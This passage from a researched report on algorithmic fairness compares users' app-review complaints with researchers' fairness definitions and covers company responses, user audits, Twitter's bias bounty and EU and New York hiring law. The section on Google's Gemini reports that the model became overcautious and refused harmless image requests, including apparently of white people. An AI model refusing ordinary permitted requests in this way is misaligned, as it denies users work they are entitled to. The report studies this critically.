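Rare stereotypes are hard to find for a different reason. If they appeared at a rate of 0.1%, a user who tried 100 pairs of names would have about a 90% chance of seeing none. She might reasonably conclude that the chatbot was fair, while another user who happened to see one might conclude the opposite.

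## Why users' complaints and researchers' definitions differ

Twitter, the New York regulator and the researchers who tested chatbots' salary advice all compared people by sex, race or both. In the largest group of fairness complaints on Google Play, users instead compared people by the phone they own.

### The two sets of counts

In a review of the research, Dehal and colleagues counted how many of 97 papers reported each type of algorithmic discrimination. The table compares those counts with the types of complaint that Rezaei Nasab and colleagues found among 91,974 flagged reviews.

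| Topic | Papers (of 97) | Flagged reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 83 | 9,715, together with race |
| Ethnicity | 58 | Counted with gender |
| Age | 20 | No type |
| Culture, including religion, political beliefs and socioeconomic status | 16 | 8,774, all under political bias |
| Disability | 15 | No type |
| Sexual orientation | 7 | No type |
| Geographical location | 4 | No type |
| Phone or other device | No heading | 18,090 |
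| Users' own content | No heading | 10,368 |
| Advertising and subscriptions | No heading | 7,418 |
| Language | No heading | 4,850 |

The two columns are on different scales because one paper can report several types of discrimination, while each review was assigned at most one. The paper counts add up to 203, about two per paper. A paper may also describe harm to thousands of people, while a review usually describes one person's experience.

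Each team's search also limited what it could find. Dehal and colleagues searched four databases for the terms "algorithm", "discrimination" and "bias", then kept the 97 of 305 papers that discussed real harm. Someone writing about late Android updates is unlikely to call them discrimination, so the empty cell for devices is partly a result of the search terms.

Even so, the papers and the reviews differ greatly in emphasis. Gender and ethnicity make up 141 of the 203 counts in the papers (69%), while gender and race make up 16% of the reviews that fit any type. Dehal and colleagues have the opposite impression, that forums and social media concentrate on gender and ethnicity while research covers a wider range of discrimination. But they give no counts for forums or social media, and their own figures show that research also concentrates on gender and ethnicity.

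Users' complaints and researchers' data also tend to come from different settings. Flagged reviews are several times more common for communication and social apps than for finance or business apps. Researchers who study software fairness mostly use data about incomes, credit and crime. The COMPAS data on reoffending, for instance, appear in 30 of the 95 studies that Nepomuceno and Petrillo examined.

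### One result against a group's rate

A user normally sees one result, while group definitions of fairness compare rates between groups. This helps explain the pattern of complaints, because a user can notice some differences from a single comparison.

The loan decisions that a few friends receive are weak evidence of a difference in refusal rates. But if an app offers dark mode only on iPhones, a friend with an iPhone and a friend with an Android phone can see the whole difference by comparing screens.

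People can easily notice a difference that affects everyone in a group, but they tend to miss a difference in rates between groups. This helps explain why users report missing features and languages, which affect everyone in the group. It explains complaints about racist bans less well, because users infer the racism from one result.

Users can also combine their results. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* describes a group of YouTube creators who found that the site was removing advertising income from LGBTQ content. A creator acting alone who lost income would have had no reason to suspect a pattern.

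Companies, too, may not know whether a complaint is about one strange case or a fault that affects a whole group unless they can find other instances of the problem. For *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems*, Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) interviewed 35 people from 25 product teams at ten large companies, then surveyed 267 people who work on machine-learning products. One interviewee, who managed a translation product, said that a hundred examples of the same fault would make it much easier to persuade colleagues to fix it. Of the survey respondents asked about tools for finding other instances of a problem, 62% said such tools would be very or extremely useful.

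### Groups that no law protects

Users compare themselves with whoever they can see, such as iPhone owners or famous creators. No law treats either as a protected group, but that is no obstacle to the mathematics. Demographic parity works for any two groups, so we can write the Android owners' complaint as a violation of this rule:

P(has the feature | Android) = P(has the feature | iPhone)

If a filter is available only on iPhones, the left side is 0% and the right side is 100%. By this measure, the app is as unequal as possible.

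This would become a legal question if phone ownership were linked to a protected characteristic. Suppose that in some country 60% of one ethnic group and 30% of another own iPhones, and everyone else has an Android phone. An iPhone-only feature would then reach the second group at 50% of the rate of the first, below the 80% threshold of the four-fifths rule. If the company made the feature work on half of the Android phones in each group, it would reach 80% of the first group and 65% of the second. The ratio would be 81%, which just passes.

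The EU directive sets no ratio, though, and a court would also consider how much the feature matters. A photo filter probably wouldn't matter much, but cheaper loans for iPhone owners might. The lender could still try to justify the difference, for example by showing that iPhone owners default less often.

Income isn't one of the nine protected characteristics in British law, so a link between phones and income matters legally only if income is in turn linked to one of them, such as race. A complaint from a user who can't afford a newer phone may therefore have a legal basis in one country but not in another, depending on which groups are poor there.

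Some decisions depend on what Wachter (2022), in *The Theory of Artificial Immutability*, calls "algorithmic groups". Some of these groups have ordinary names, such as dog owners, gamblers or video gamers. Others are based on patterns in mouse movements, web traffic or the pixels of a picture that nobody could describe in words. If a lender's model found a link between gaming and earnings, gamers could lose out on loans. They would have a discrimination case only if they could link gaming to a protected characteristic, such as sex, and Wachter thinks such links are rare in practice.

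European judges have been reluctant to add new protected groups. The EU's Court of Justice decided that obesity is not a protected ground, though it can be covered if it amounts to a disability. In another case, a man's civil partner could not get a survivor's pension because the rules required them to have formed the partnership before the man turned 60, when civil partnerships were not yet legal. The man claimed discrimination based on the combination of age and sexual orientation, but the court refused to recognise a combined category when neither ground amounted to discrimination alone.

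Wachter finds that most of the reasons for protecting groups like women or ethnic minorities don't apply to groups that algorithms create, such as gamers. Gamers have no history of oppression comparable to that of ethnic minorities, and a company that sorts people by mouse movements probably doesn't regard some of them as inferior. But people in these groups can lose the same things, such as jobs, loans and the ability to plan their lives. They also can't leave a group if they don't know it exists, or if the software keeps changing its boundaries. Wachter calls this "artificial immutability", because membership is as hard to change in practice as a characteristic someone was born with.

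On this view, the Android owners have a weak case because they know which group they are in and can leave it by buying another phone, though that may be expensive. The creator with 38,000 followers who suddenly got fewer than 200 views has a stronger case because they can't tell what changed or what to do about it. This ranking depends on how much control the user has, which neither the count of reviews nor the list of protected characteristics measures.

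It is hard to decide how far protection against this kind of sorting should extend. Spam filters also sort people by patterns they can't see, but few people would want to sue over each one. Wachter's emphasis on important goals helps separate the cases. A lender that scored applicants by their mouse movements would be a clear case for protection, while a hobbyist's video views probably wouldn't be. Someone who earns a living from videos is somewhere in between. Wachter also argues that disclosure would not solve the problem, because knowing about a process they can't control doesn't help people reach their goals.

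### The model, the product and the groups a team thinks of

Users judge the whole product, while software engineering researchers look mainly at the model. Of the 95 studies Nepomuceno and Petrillo reviewed, 64 dealt with bias from the model and 34 with bias in the data. Only 13 dealt with bias from people's decisions, such as what to build and for whom.

This is a good explanation for the gap between reviews and software research, but it doesn't apply to all researchers. Dehal and colleagues found that authors in law, social science and healthcare wrote more directly about harm to people, while computing papers often discussed technical remedies. People who build products may also think about the whole system. One of Holstein and colleagues' interviewees, who worked on teaching software, said the team looked at how the software affected different groups of students, much as in a drug trial,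 rather than checking individual models for unfairness.

Product teams are limited in a different way, because they test for the groups and faults they think of. One team spent many months on gender and racial bias in software that describes pictures, then learned after the launch that the software was labelling mosques and synagogues as churches. In another case, customers complained that a system recognised celebrities from some countries but misidentified major stars from others. A developer explained that adding more pictures was hard because nobody on the team knew what all these people looked like.

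Even a team that tests carefully may choose the wrong groups to compare. A technical director told Holstein and colleagues that people usually start with attributes such as ethnicity and gender. The director thought that whether the writer is a native speaker may matter more for software that marks essays.

About half of the survey respondents (51%) said it was very or extremely accurate that their team often found serious problems only after releasing a system. Among those whose teams had found no fairness problems, 80% suspected that some existed. We can't infer from these figures how common the problem is across the industry, particularly now, because the survey is from 2018 and people passed it on to their contacts. The researchers also sought interviewees from teams that had already received press coverage for unfair products, so they were likely to hear about unexpected problems. But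 those people may have cared more about fairness than most, and teams that care less would probably miss more problems.

Blind spots explain why complaints surprise companies, but not why researchers and users disagree about what counts as unfair. A company could learn from its reviews that Android owners feel cheated and still not see this as a fairness problem.

### Process, depiction and the meaning of "bias"

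Users often object to how a company reached a decision, or to how the software depicts them, while most fairness measures concern outcomes. Sorathiya and Ginde list complaints that moderation is "two-faced", that a chatbot doesn't let users choose between a male and a female voice, and that autocorrect changes the gender of an emoji. None of these complaints involves losing a loan or a job. Some of Holstein and colleagues' interviewees met the same mismatch when they searched the research literature for a suitable measure. They found mostly measures for sharing out limited goods, but their own problems were stereotypes in search results or picture captions.

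This explanation is better supported for complaints about depiction than for complaints about process. When researchers told online workers whether they had passed a test for better-paid work, the result affected fairness ratings far more than openness about the method did, so some people who complain about the process may mainly dislike the result. Complaints about process can also fit an existing definition. For example, moderators who are "two-faced" treat similar posts differently, which violates individual fairness.

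Users and researchers also mean different things by "bias". An Android owner who calls an app "biased" towards Apple means that the company favours Apple users. A statistician uses "bias" for error that leans consistently in one direction, whether or not it harms anyone. Nepomuceno and Petrillo use "user bias" for the assumptions of the people who make the software, not for anything about its users.

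These differences affect how researchers find and count complaints, as the disagreements between trained labellers showed, but they can't be the main explanation. The person who asked why iPhones had a dark mode never used the word "bias", and the complaint would still be about phones if everyone agreed on what the word meant.

### Decisions that leave nothing to review

The most serious decisions are often the hardest for the people affected to see. If Facebook never shows someone a job advertisement, they don't know to complain, and a rejected applicant rarely learns how the employer scored anyone else. This could explain why users tend to complain about social apps, where they can compare likes, while researchers mostly study credit and crime.

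However, app reviews may contain few complaints about loans for at least two other reasons. People may open a social app several times a day but apply for a loan once every few years, so the social app would get more complaints even if its unfairness were no easier to see. People with a serious grievance about a loan may also write to a regulator instead, as some Apple Card customers did. The gap between app categories is also uncertain.

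Users are unlikely to report decisions they cannot see, which is probably the best reason not to let complaints set the research agenda. If researchers studied only what users report, they would spend far more time on dark mode than on hiring, which would get very little attention.

### Matching each complaint to a definition

Most of the six types can be expressed by some fairness definition, though not always one that anyone could check.

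| Complaint type | Definition that could express it | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal features across devices | Demographic parity between owners of different phones | The law doesn't protect the groups |
| Missing languages | Demographic parity between speakers of different languages | No app can support every language |
| Users' own content | Individual fairness between creators | Nobody has an agreed measure of how similar two videos are |
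| Political censorship | Equal false positive rates for removing posts | Someone has to decide which posts broke the rules |
| Gender and race | Several, depending on the complaint | The data may have no category for the user |
| Advertising and subscriptions | Usually none | The user compares the app with a promise, not with other people |

A missing language is much like a missing feature, but it is much more closely linked to a protected characteristic. An app with no Urdu version gives 0% of Urdu readers a version they can read. One user asked why an app didn't translate Hausa, and whether the company disliked Africans. The company replied that the app did support some Hausa features, so the user was at least partly mistaken. But if the app had not supported Hausa, the omission would have disadvantaged mainly people from one part of the world. Strict demographic parity would require supporting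 every language, so a company needs some further principle, such as supporting any language that a certain number of its users read.

A creator who gets fewer views than a friend could appeal to individual fairness, which says that similar videos should have similar chances of reaching people. Whether this complaint holds up depends mostly on how similarity is measured. Viewer response, the obvious measure, can hide unfair treatment because viewers can respond only to videos the app shows them. A video that the app rarely showed would look unpopular, and its low reach would look justified.

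Complaints about political censorship can be right under one definition of fairness and wrong under another. Suppose supporters of party X and party Y each write 10,000 posts, and 1,000 of the posts from X's supporters and 300 from Y's break the rules. Moderators remove 90% of the posts that break the rules and, by mistake, 1% of the rest.

| | Party X | Party Y |
|---|---|---|
| Posts that break the rules, removed | 900 | 270 |
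| Other posts, removed by mistake | 90 | 97 |
| All removed posts | 990 | 367 |

Supporters of party X lose 2.7 times as many posts, so the app fails demographic parity and they have reason to feel singled out. But the app satisfies equalized odds, because it makes both kinds of mistake at the same rate for each party, and the company would say this shows that the app is fair. Supporters of party X could reply that the rules themselves target what they tend to say. Equalized odds doesn't test for that, because it only measures how accurately the app applies the rules.

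The reviews about gender and race need different definitions. For filters that suit only girls, we could compare how many filters men and women can use. For a ban over someone's appearance, we would compare how often the app bans innocent users of each race. The complaint from a user whose sexuality wasn't among an app's options is harder to fit to a definition. Every group definition sorts people into categories before comparing them, so it can't account for a complaint that the right category doesn't exist. Dehal and colleagues note a similar problem in research, where prediction algorithms mostly distinguish only men and women, leaving out non-binary people.

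Complaints about advertising and subscriptions fit researchers' definitions worst. The subscriber who could skip only a couple of times was probably treated like every other subscriber, and an app that breaks the same promise to everyone satisfies all the definitions that compare people. A few of these complaints do involve groups. One user wrote that a subscription was too costly for third-world countries, and another that children don't have much money. Charging everybody the same price passes a test for causal discrimination, since changing the country on an account doesn't change the price. But it would fail demographic parity if we compared the share of people in each country who can afford the app.

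Reviews about devices and languages make up 22,940 of the 59,215 reviews that fit a type, or 39%. The definition for these is simple, and anyone with two phones or a list of languages can check whether an app meets it. Reviews about users' own content, political censorship, and gender and race make up another 49%. Definitions exist for most of these, but only the company has the data to check them. The remaining 13% are about advertising and subscriptions, which mostly fit no definition. These shares are rough, because they treat every review in a group as typical of it, but they suggest that the definitions are flexible enough for most complaints and that the disagreement is mainly about which groups matter and who holds the data.

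### Whether these are just dissatisfied customers

Many of these complaints look like ordinary dissatisfaction, in which people say "unfair" to mean "annoying". One reviewer thought it unfair that a product had sold out before loyal customers could buy it. The classifier sometimes flagged such reviews, although the researchers didn't count them as fairness reviews. *What Users Think of Generative AI* (Hossain, Jahan and Shammo, 2026) analyses 17,012 reviews of six generative AI apps and treats similar grievances about account trouble, advertisements and subscription prices as barriers to adoption, without mentioning fairness. If researchers call all of this unfairness, the 9,715 reviews about gender and race may get lost among complaints about prices.

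A complaint can express dissatisfaction and also raise a fairness concern. An Android owner who wrote that Android users deserve the same treatment as Apple users was dissatisfied, but also made a definite claim about unequal treatment that is easy to check. Complaints that seem ordinary can also involve serious problems. Sorathiya and Ginde's list includes users who had to pay for access to their own personal data, which sounds like a complaint about price but may also be a matter of legal rights.

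Fairness has never meant only equal treatment of groups. Most people would also call it unfair to take someone's money and not deliver what they paid for. But broken promises are mainly a matter for consumer law, and calling them unfair doesn't mean that discrimination researchers should deal with them.

To tell whether a complaint is about inequality, it would help to ask whether it would disappear if everyone got the worse treatment. The user who wanted dark mode because light mode hurt their eyes would gain nothing if iPhones lost it too. That complaint is about the product, and the iPhone mainly shows that dark mode is possible. The user who resented getting updates last might be satisfied if everyone got them on the same day, even a later one, because that complaint is about the comparison with other users. Rezaei Nasab and colleagues classify both as unequal features, so we don't know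 how many of the 18,090 device complaints are about inequality.

The objection therefore seems right about most complaints about advertising and subscriptions, partly right about devices, and mostly wrong about the rest. A company should probably answer all of these complaints, but a researcher who reports a single total for "fairness concerns" will mislead people.

### When a fix for unfairness draws complaints

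In February 2024 Google received many fairness complaints about how its chatbot Gemini generated images of people, a feature it had adjusted partly to make it fairer. Users objected to pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and to what Gizmodo (2024) called an "apparent refusal" to generate images of white people. Critics including Elon Musk called the company "woke" (Morris, 2024, *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*). Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people on 22 February, about three weeks after launching the feature.

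Raghavan (2024), a Google senior vice president, gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Because Gemini had users all over the world, Google had tuned it to show a range of people when someone asked for, say, football players. The tuning did not account for requests where a range made no sense. Separately, the model had become much more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests. Raghavan denied that Google had wanted it to refuse to show any particular group.

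Complaints about soldiers and Vikings need a different test from complaints about refusals. A good test for refusals would be to ask Gemini for "a white veterinarian with a dog" and "a Black veterinarian with a dog" a hundred times each and count the refusals. Raghavan gave no refusal rates by race, and they can't be calculated from individual users' screenshots, so we can't tell whether Gemini refused to show white people more often than people of other races, or by how much.

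The historical pictures raise the question of whom Gemini should show. Raghavan's answer was that it should show a range of people when the request doesn't specify who they are, and follow the request when it names a type of person or a historical setting. That rule settles what to show for Vikings or veterinarians. But when a user asks for an American chief executive, Gemini could either match the workforce or show a broad range of people, and a user who expects one will find the other biased.

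Another company ran into this before Google. One of Holstein and colleagues' interviewees worked on a search engine that showed mainly pictures of white men for the search "CEO". The team tried ways of changing the results, but many people in user studies were uncomfortable with the idea because they saw the results as an objective picture of society and thought it unethical to manipulate them. The interviewee thought there was a strong argument for showing as many types of image as possible.

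Other teams found that fixes caused new unfairness. Some teams blocked particular outputs or stopped responding to certain requests, which harmed some groups of users. A developer said that even when a system scored better on the team's measures, users noticed it had become worse for their purposes. In the survey, 71% said that tools for predicting such side effects would be very or extremely useful.

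One team avoided choosing a target. Its image-captioning software kept labelling female doctors as nurses, so the team replaced both words with "healthcare professional". This made the captions less informative but stopped the errors. An image generator can't be similarly vague, because it has to draw a particular person.

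## Answering complaints through replies, repairs and legal routes

Google publicly explained why Gemini had drawn Black Nazi soldiers, but most people who complain about an app get no reply. App owners answered 4,911 (about 5%) of the 91,974 reviews that Rezaei Nasab and colleagues had flagged, often with a stock phrase such as an apology.

### The reasons that app owners give

The researchers drew 2,248 of these replies at random and found six causes in them.

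| Cause the company gave | Complaint | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright | An Android user wants the iPhone's emojis | There is a copyright problem |
| Development complexity | Filters are available only on iPhones | Android filters are harder to build, and the team is still working on them |
| Faults | The app banned a user for no reason | The ban may have been a mistake |
| External factors | The app advertised $6.99 a month, then charged nearly $75 for a year | Google handles payments, so the user should ask Google |
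| Development cost | Children can't afford the subscription they need to search for songs | The team is small and popular songs are expensive |
| User misunderstanding | A user thinks it's impossible to cancel a $3 subscription | Users can cancel at any time by following the instructions |

These replies are weak evidence of what caused the problems. Google processes payments for many apps, so the reply about the $75 charge may be true. But the user complained that the offer was misleading, and the company presumably wrote the offer, which Google's support staff can't make clearer. The user had probably signed up for a discounted annual plan without realising it, since twelve months at $6.99 would cost $83.88.

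Other customers can also read the reply, and blaming copyright looks better than admitting that the company gives Android users lower priority. The person replying may work in customer support and never have looked into the fault. Even an honest reply can leave out a choice the company made. Android filters may well be harder to build, but the company could have held back the iPhone filters until both versions were ready.

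Users can check some of these reasons. For example, someone who thinks they can't cancel a subscription can try the instructions. But nobody outside the company can check how hard an Android filter is to build.

A random sample of 2,248 replies is large enough to estimate the share that give each cause to within about two percentage points, but the researchers published no shares, so faults could be the cause given in 2% of the replies or 40%. The sample also doesn't cover the 87,063 reviews that got no reply. Creators who asked why their videos had lost views rarely got a concrete answer, so the six causes may leave out the reasons behind one of the largest types of complaint.

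### How companies ask users to look for problems

Some companies involve users before complaints arrive. *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* reports interviews with 12 people at nine technology companies, all of whom had asked users to help find unfair behaviour in AI products. Eight had used fairness toolkits, programs that calculate measures like those in the lending example. They found that the toolkits gave only overall numbers and couldn't explain why a particular result offended someone.

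Five of the 12 also wanted users' own words so they could persuade colleagues. One said stories of bad experiences moved business managers far more than graphs did. This suggests a detailed complaint can be useful inside a company even when it proves little about how often a problem occurs.

The interviewees had difficulty at almost every stage. One team tried to work out which groups to recruit but gave up counting when it considered combinations of characteristics. Six interviewees relied on personal contacts to find participants, so they struggled to reach communities that nobody on the team knew. For example, an American company with few Asian employees couldn't easily find Japanese and Korean users to judge whether its labels for the sea between the two countries might offend.

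Instructing users was also difficult. Without guidance, some misunderstood the task or left out details that the team needed. But a question like "is this output biased towards women?" directs users to a fault the team has already thought of, when the team wants help finding others.

Combining the results is hard because a majority vote can hide the problem. Suppose 100 people test a translation product, and five of them come from a region where one translated phrase is an insult. A majority vote would clear the product even if all five flagged the phrase, because the other 95 would notice nothing. To notice this, the team has to know where each tester comes from, and all 12 interviewees said that privacy or legal concerns made such information hard to get.

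Finding a problem doesn't guarantee that a company will fix it. Eight of the 12 interviewees said companies give priority to some users' reports over others'. One said that a business team would have to deal with concerns from a large group of researchers at a major institute before those from one user at a community college. Another struggled to get resources to test language products with marginalised communities, because the company's data scientists first wanted large-scale evidence, and little existed about people whom the company had never treated as users.

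Six interviewees worried about publicity. One team had invited users to look for faults, and some posted the worst results on social media instead of reporting them. The company had reason to be upset, but publicity is the main way users can put pressure on a company that ignores them. The researchers suggest borrowing a practice from computer security, in which someone who finds a flaw reports it privately and publishes it only if the company misses a deadline. That seems a reasonable compromise, though a deadline is harder to set for a stereotype than for a security flaw because people may disagree about whether the stereotype has been fixed.

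All 12 worked in the United States, mostly at large companies, and cared about the subject. Companies that have never tried this probably handle users' reports worse.

### Tools that turn opinions into audits

A user who thinks a moderation system is unfair normally has only a few examples to point to. *End-User Audits* (Lam, Gordon and colleagues, 2022) presents IndieLabel, a tool that helps one person examine a whole system. The researchers tried it on Perspective API, which newspapers use to moderate their comment sections by scoring how toxic each comment is.

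Stanford HAI's *A DIY Approach to Algorithmic Audits* (2022) describes a tool for which the user first rates about 20 comments on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". The sample includes extra comments near the border between toxic and acceptable, where people disagree most. In about 30 seconds, the tool trains a model to predict how the user would rate thousands of other comments. It can do this from so few ratings because the model also learns patterns from Perspective's training data, which contains individual ratings from many people.

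The user then picks a topic, such as a group of insults, and sees where Perspective's scores differ from the ratings predicted for them. They choose examples, add notes and send a report to the developers. An audit of several topics takes about half an hour.

Seventeen people without technical training tried a tool for checking Perspective. They found problems that experts had already documented and some that had received little attention. Perspective missed veiled forms of hate and wrongly flagged slurs that the targeted groups have reclaimed. A company could use the same method to check a system that rates job applicants, but the tool needs ratings of the same items from many different people, which a hiring company may not have.

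IndieLabel shows where a person and a system disagree, but the system isn't always wrong. When participants examined a slur for people with intellectual disabilities, some objected only to its use as an insult, while others wanted it removed everywhere, so no setting could satisfy both groups. The comparison also relies on predictions of the user's opinions, which may be wrong, so users should reread the examples before reporting them.

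The systems examined in audits like these can also shut down. Perspective API will close on 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, and after that nobody will be able to rerun the participants' tests to see whether the faults persist.

Newer tools rely more on AI agents. *Who Does What in AI Auditing* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) proposes a workflow in which agents suggest prompts that might produce harmful answers, point out possible faults, and draft the user's report. Another agent combines many reports for the company's staff. That would help the interviewee who asked how anyone was supposed to find the most valuable information in thousands of audit reports. But suggested prompts can steer users like leading questions, so it would be worth comparing what people find with and without them.

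### Twitter's bias bounty

In August 2021 Twitter offered prizes to people who found harms in its image-cropping model. It published the model and the cropping code, and scored entries using a guide that gave different points to different kinds of harm. Entrants also had to explain why their approach mattered, and judges graded both the explanation and the code.

Twitter's *Sharing learnings from the first algorithmic bias bounty challenge* describes the winning entries. The first-prize entry altered faces and showed that the model favoured slimmer, younger, more feminine and lighter-skinned ones. The second showed that the model rarely selected people with white hair in group pictures. The third showed that it favoured English over Arabic script in memes, and another prize went to a test showing that it favoured emojis with lighter skin.

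Twitter's own studies had compared faces only by race and gender, so the bounty revealed faults that the company hadn't looked for. The finding about Arabic script resembles the complaints about languages in app reviews.

Twitter's bounty was a small experiment, though. AlgorithmWatch's *Twitter's algorithmic bias bug bounty could be the way forward* points out that five winners shared $7,000. It also criticises Twitter for opening a relatively unimportant algorithm, which anyone could already test by posting pictures, instead of the one that ranks posts or chooses advertisements. By August Twitter had stopped cropping most pictures, so it had little to lose from bad results. The bounty is good evidence that outsiders can quickly find overlooked biases when they have the model, but weak evidence that companies will open systems they still depend on.

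### Handling one complaint from start to finish

A company can handle most complaints without a bounty or a special tool. It can record the complaint, identify the comparison the user is making, choose a fairness definition that fits it, test the software, reply with reasons, and fix the problem. The request for Urdu support illustrates these steps. The user wrote in a review that many people in India, Pakistan and the Gulf countries can read and write only Urdu.

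The record should keep the user's exact words, along with the app version, country and phone language. "Urdu support" could mean translated menus, an Urdu keyboard, correct right-to-left display, or a chatbot that understands Urdu. Each would go to a different team, so someone should ask the user which they meant. The company should also search for similar requests written in other languages, since a person who reads only Urdu is unlikely to write a review in English.

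The user is comparing people who read only Urdu with people who read a language the app offers. The comparison doesn't cover all Urdu speakers, because many also read English or Hindi. Language can stand in for ethnic origin, so the company should treat the complaint as possible indirect discrimination, even if it left Urdu out only to save money.

Demographic parity applies when an app lacks a language, and this app fails it completely. Fairness definitions based on error rates don't apply yet, because there is no Urdu version whose errors could be measured.

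The company already knows the menus aren't in Urdu, so the test should measure how many people this affects. Counting current users would give too low a number, because people who can't read the menus leave. Suppose 40,000 people with phones set to Urdu installed the app last year, and 10% were still using it a month later, compared with 30% of people whose language the app offers. If the Urdu group had stayed at the same rate, the app would have kept 8,000 more users. This estimate is rough, since phones set to Urdu may also be older or have slower connections, and it leaves out the many people who read Urdu but keep their phones in English.

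If the app includes a chatbot, the company should test that too before it translates anything. Fluent speakers could write the same 300 requests in Urdu and English and grade the answers against the same checklist. If 90% of the English answers are useful and only 75% of the Urdu ones are, the gap is far larger than chance would produce. Translated menus would then lead Urdu speakers to a chatbot that serves them badly, giving them a new reason to complain.

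A good reply, written in both Urdu and English, would tell the user that the menus aren't available in Urdu, what the company found, and what it will do and by when. If the chatbot isn't good enough yet, the reply should say so. It should also explain how to object, because the user may know something that the tests missed. "Thanks for your feedback" or an unexplained promise to keep improving does none of this.

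The company might repair the menus first and leave the chatbot until its answers improve. Afterwards it should check whether people with phones set to Urdu now stay as long as other users, and have people who read only Urdu try the new version. If the company decides a translation costs too much, it should be able to name the number of readers at which it would pay for one, and apply that number to every language. Otherwise it will be hard to show that the decision wasn't based on who the readers are.

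### Legal routes in the European Union

A user who gets no satisfactory answer can sometimes turn to the law. The EU's Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, has applied in full since February 2024. A platform that removes a post, limits who can see it or suspends an account because it thinks the user broke the law or the platform's rules must tell the user why. On all but the smallest platforms, the user has at least six months to appeal free of charge, and the platform can't leave the decision entirely to software. A user who loses can go to an independent dispute body, whose decision doesn't bind the platform, or complain to a national regulator.

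This would help the user who believed an app had banned them because of their race, if the Act covers that app. They would at least learn which rule the company thought they had broken. The creator whose views collapsed would probably get less help, because the duty to explain covers penalties for breaking rules, not ordinary changes in ranking. Platforms must publish the main factors in their recommendation systems, but a creator can't learn from a general list why one video failed.

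The EU's AI Act is less useful for discrimination complaints so far. Since August 2026, anyone with reason to think a company has broken it can complain to a national authority. Some bans have applied since February 2025, including one on using people's faces or other biometric data to infer their race. But the duties most relevant to discrimination, such as checking training data for bias, cover "high-risk" systems like software that screens job applicants or assesses borrowers. An amendment postponed those duties to 2 December 2027, and for some systems to 2 August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions made with high-risk systems, but this probably won't help many people until the postponed duties apply.

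In December 2026, a rejected job applicant in the EU still depends mainly on older equality law. That law was enough for the Dutch ruling against Facebook's job advertisements, and it doesn't require proof that a system counts as high-risk.

### New York City's hiring law

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) covers automated tools that employers use in hiring and promotion. *Null Compliance* (2024) describes it as the first law in the world to make companies conduct and publish bias audits of commercial algorithms, a requirement that began in July 2023. The audits measure only disparate impact by race and gender, so an applicant who suspects that a tool marks down older or disabled people will find nothing about it in the audit.

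Few employers have published an audit. Gerchick et al. (2025) searched for all public audits up to early November 2024 and found 44 reports covering 116 audits. Only about 2% of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies, had published one. PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring* reports that employers have broad discretion to decide whether the law covers them. The law applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace human decisions, and some employers say theirs don't. Many also don't record applicants' race and gender, which they would need for an audit.

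New York City enforces Local Law 144 mainly by responding to complaints. New York State's comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined this work in a December 2025 report. According to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the audit covered July 2023 to June 2025. The comptroller counted only two complaints about hiring tools in that period.

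Such a small number does not show that employers were obeying the law. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the comptroller's staff found 17 possible violations at 32 companies where the city's own agency had found one. Many of these may concern missing notices or audits rather than discrimination.

DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) says the comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective" and criticised its handling of complaints. A bigger problem is that applicants often don't know an employer is using AI, as the comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100percentbronx (2025), points out. Employers that break the law by hiding their tools are therefore the least likely to attract complaints, so a city that waits for complaints will tend to investigate employers that were open about theirs. Checking employers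 at random would help more than a better complaints form. Timko and Schmidt report that the city has agreed to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations.

### Federal law and the Workday case

American federal law forbids employers to use hiring practices that cause an unjustified disparate impact by race or sex. In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to make enforcing disparate-impact rules a low priority. An order can't repeal a statute, so people can still sue, but they can expect less help from the government. This is a serious loss for people with complaints about software, because a company that never gave its model an applicant's race can usually deny intending to discriminate, which leaves the effects as the main thing to argue about.

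The best-known private case concerns Workday, whose software many employers use to handle job applications. Derek Mobley sued the company in 2023, saying its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He says the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before any employer considered him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*, 2026).

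A long run of rejections doesn't prove much without a comparison. An applicant with a 2% chance of getting through each time would be rejected 100 times in a row about 13% of the time. With a 5% chance, that would happen less than 1% of the time. An unusually long run could also reflect a weak CV or a crowded field. But 100 employers are unlikely to share a prejudice against one man, so if something other than his qualifications explains the rejections, the software they all used is an obvious place to look.

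In 2024 the court let the case go ahead on the theory that Workday had acted as an agent of the employers who used its software. In 2025 it allowed other applicants aged 40 or over to join the age claim. If the agent theory succeeds, applicants could challenge one supplier instead of suing each employer over a single rejection.

In June 2026 the judge refused another request to dismiss claims against Workday (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). The judge was also sceptical of Workday's argument that California's civil rights laws don't apply to the case. The judge replied that the Californian company's reasoning would expose it to the laws of all 50 states and of other countries (Law360, *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*).

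When a court refuses to dismiss a claim, it decides only that the claim could succeed if the facts are as the plaintiff says. No court has found that Workday's software discriminates. The lawsuit's main advantage over an ordinary complaint is that a court can order Workday to hand over its records. The plaintiffs could then compare how often the software rejected older, Black and disabled applicants with how often it rejected similarly qualified applicants outside those groups. Mobley couldn't have done that from his own rejection letters, and an audit under New York City's law would have covered race but not age or disability.
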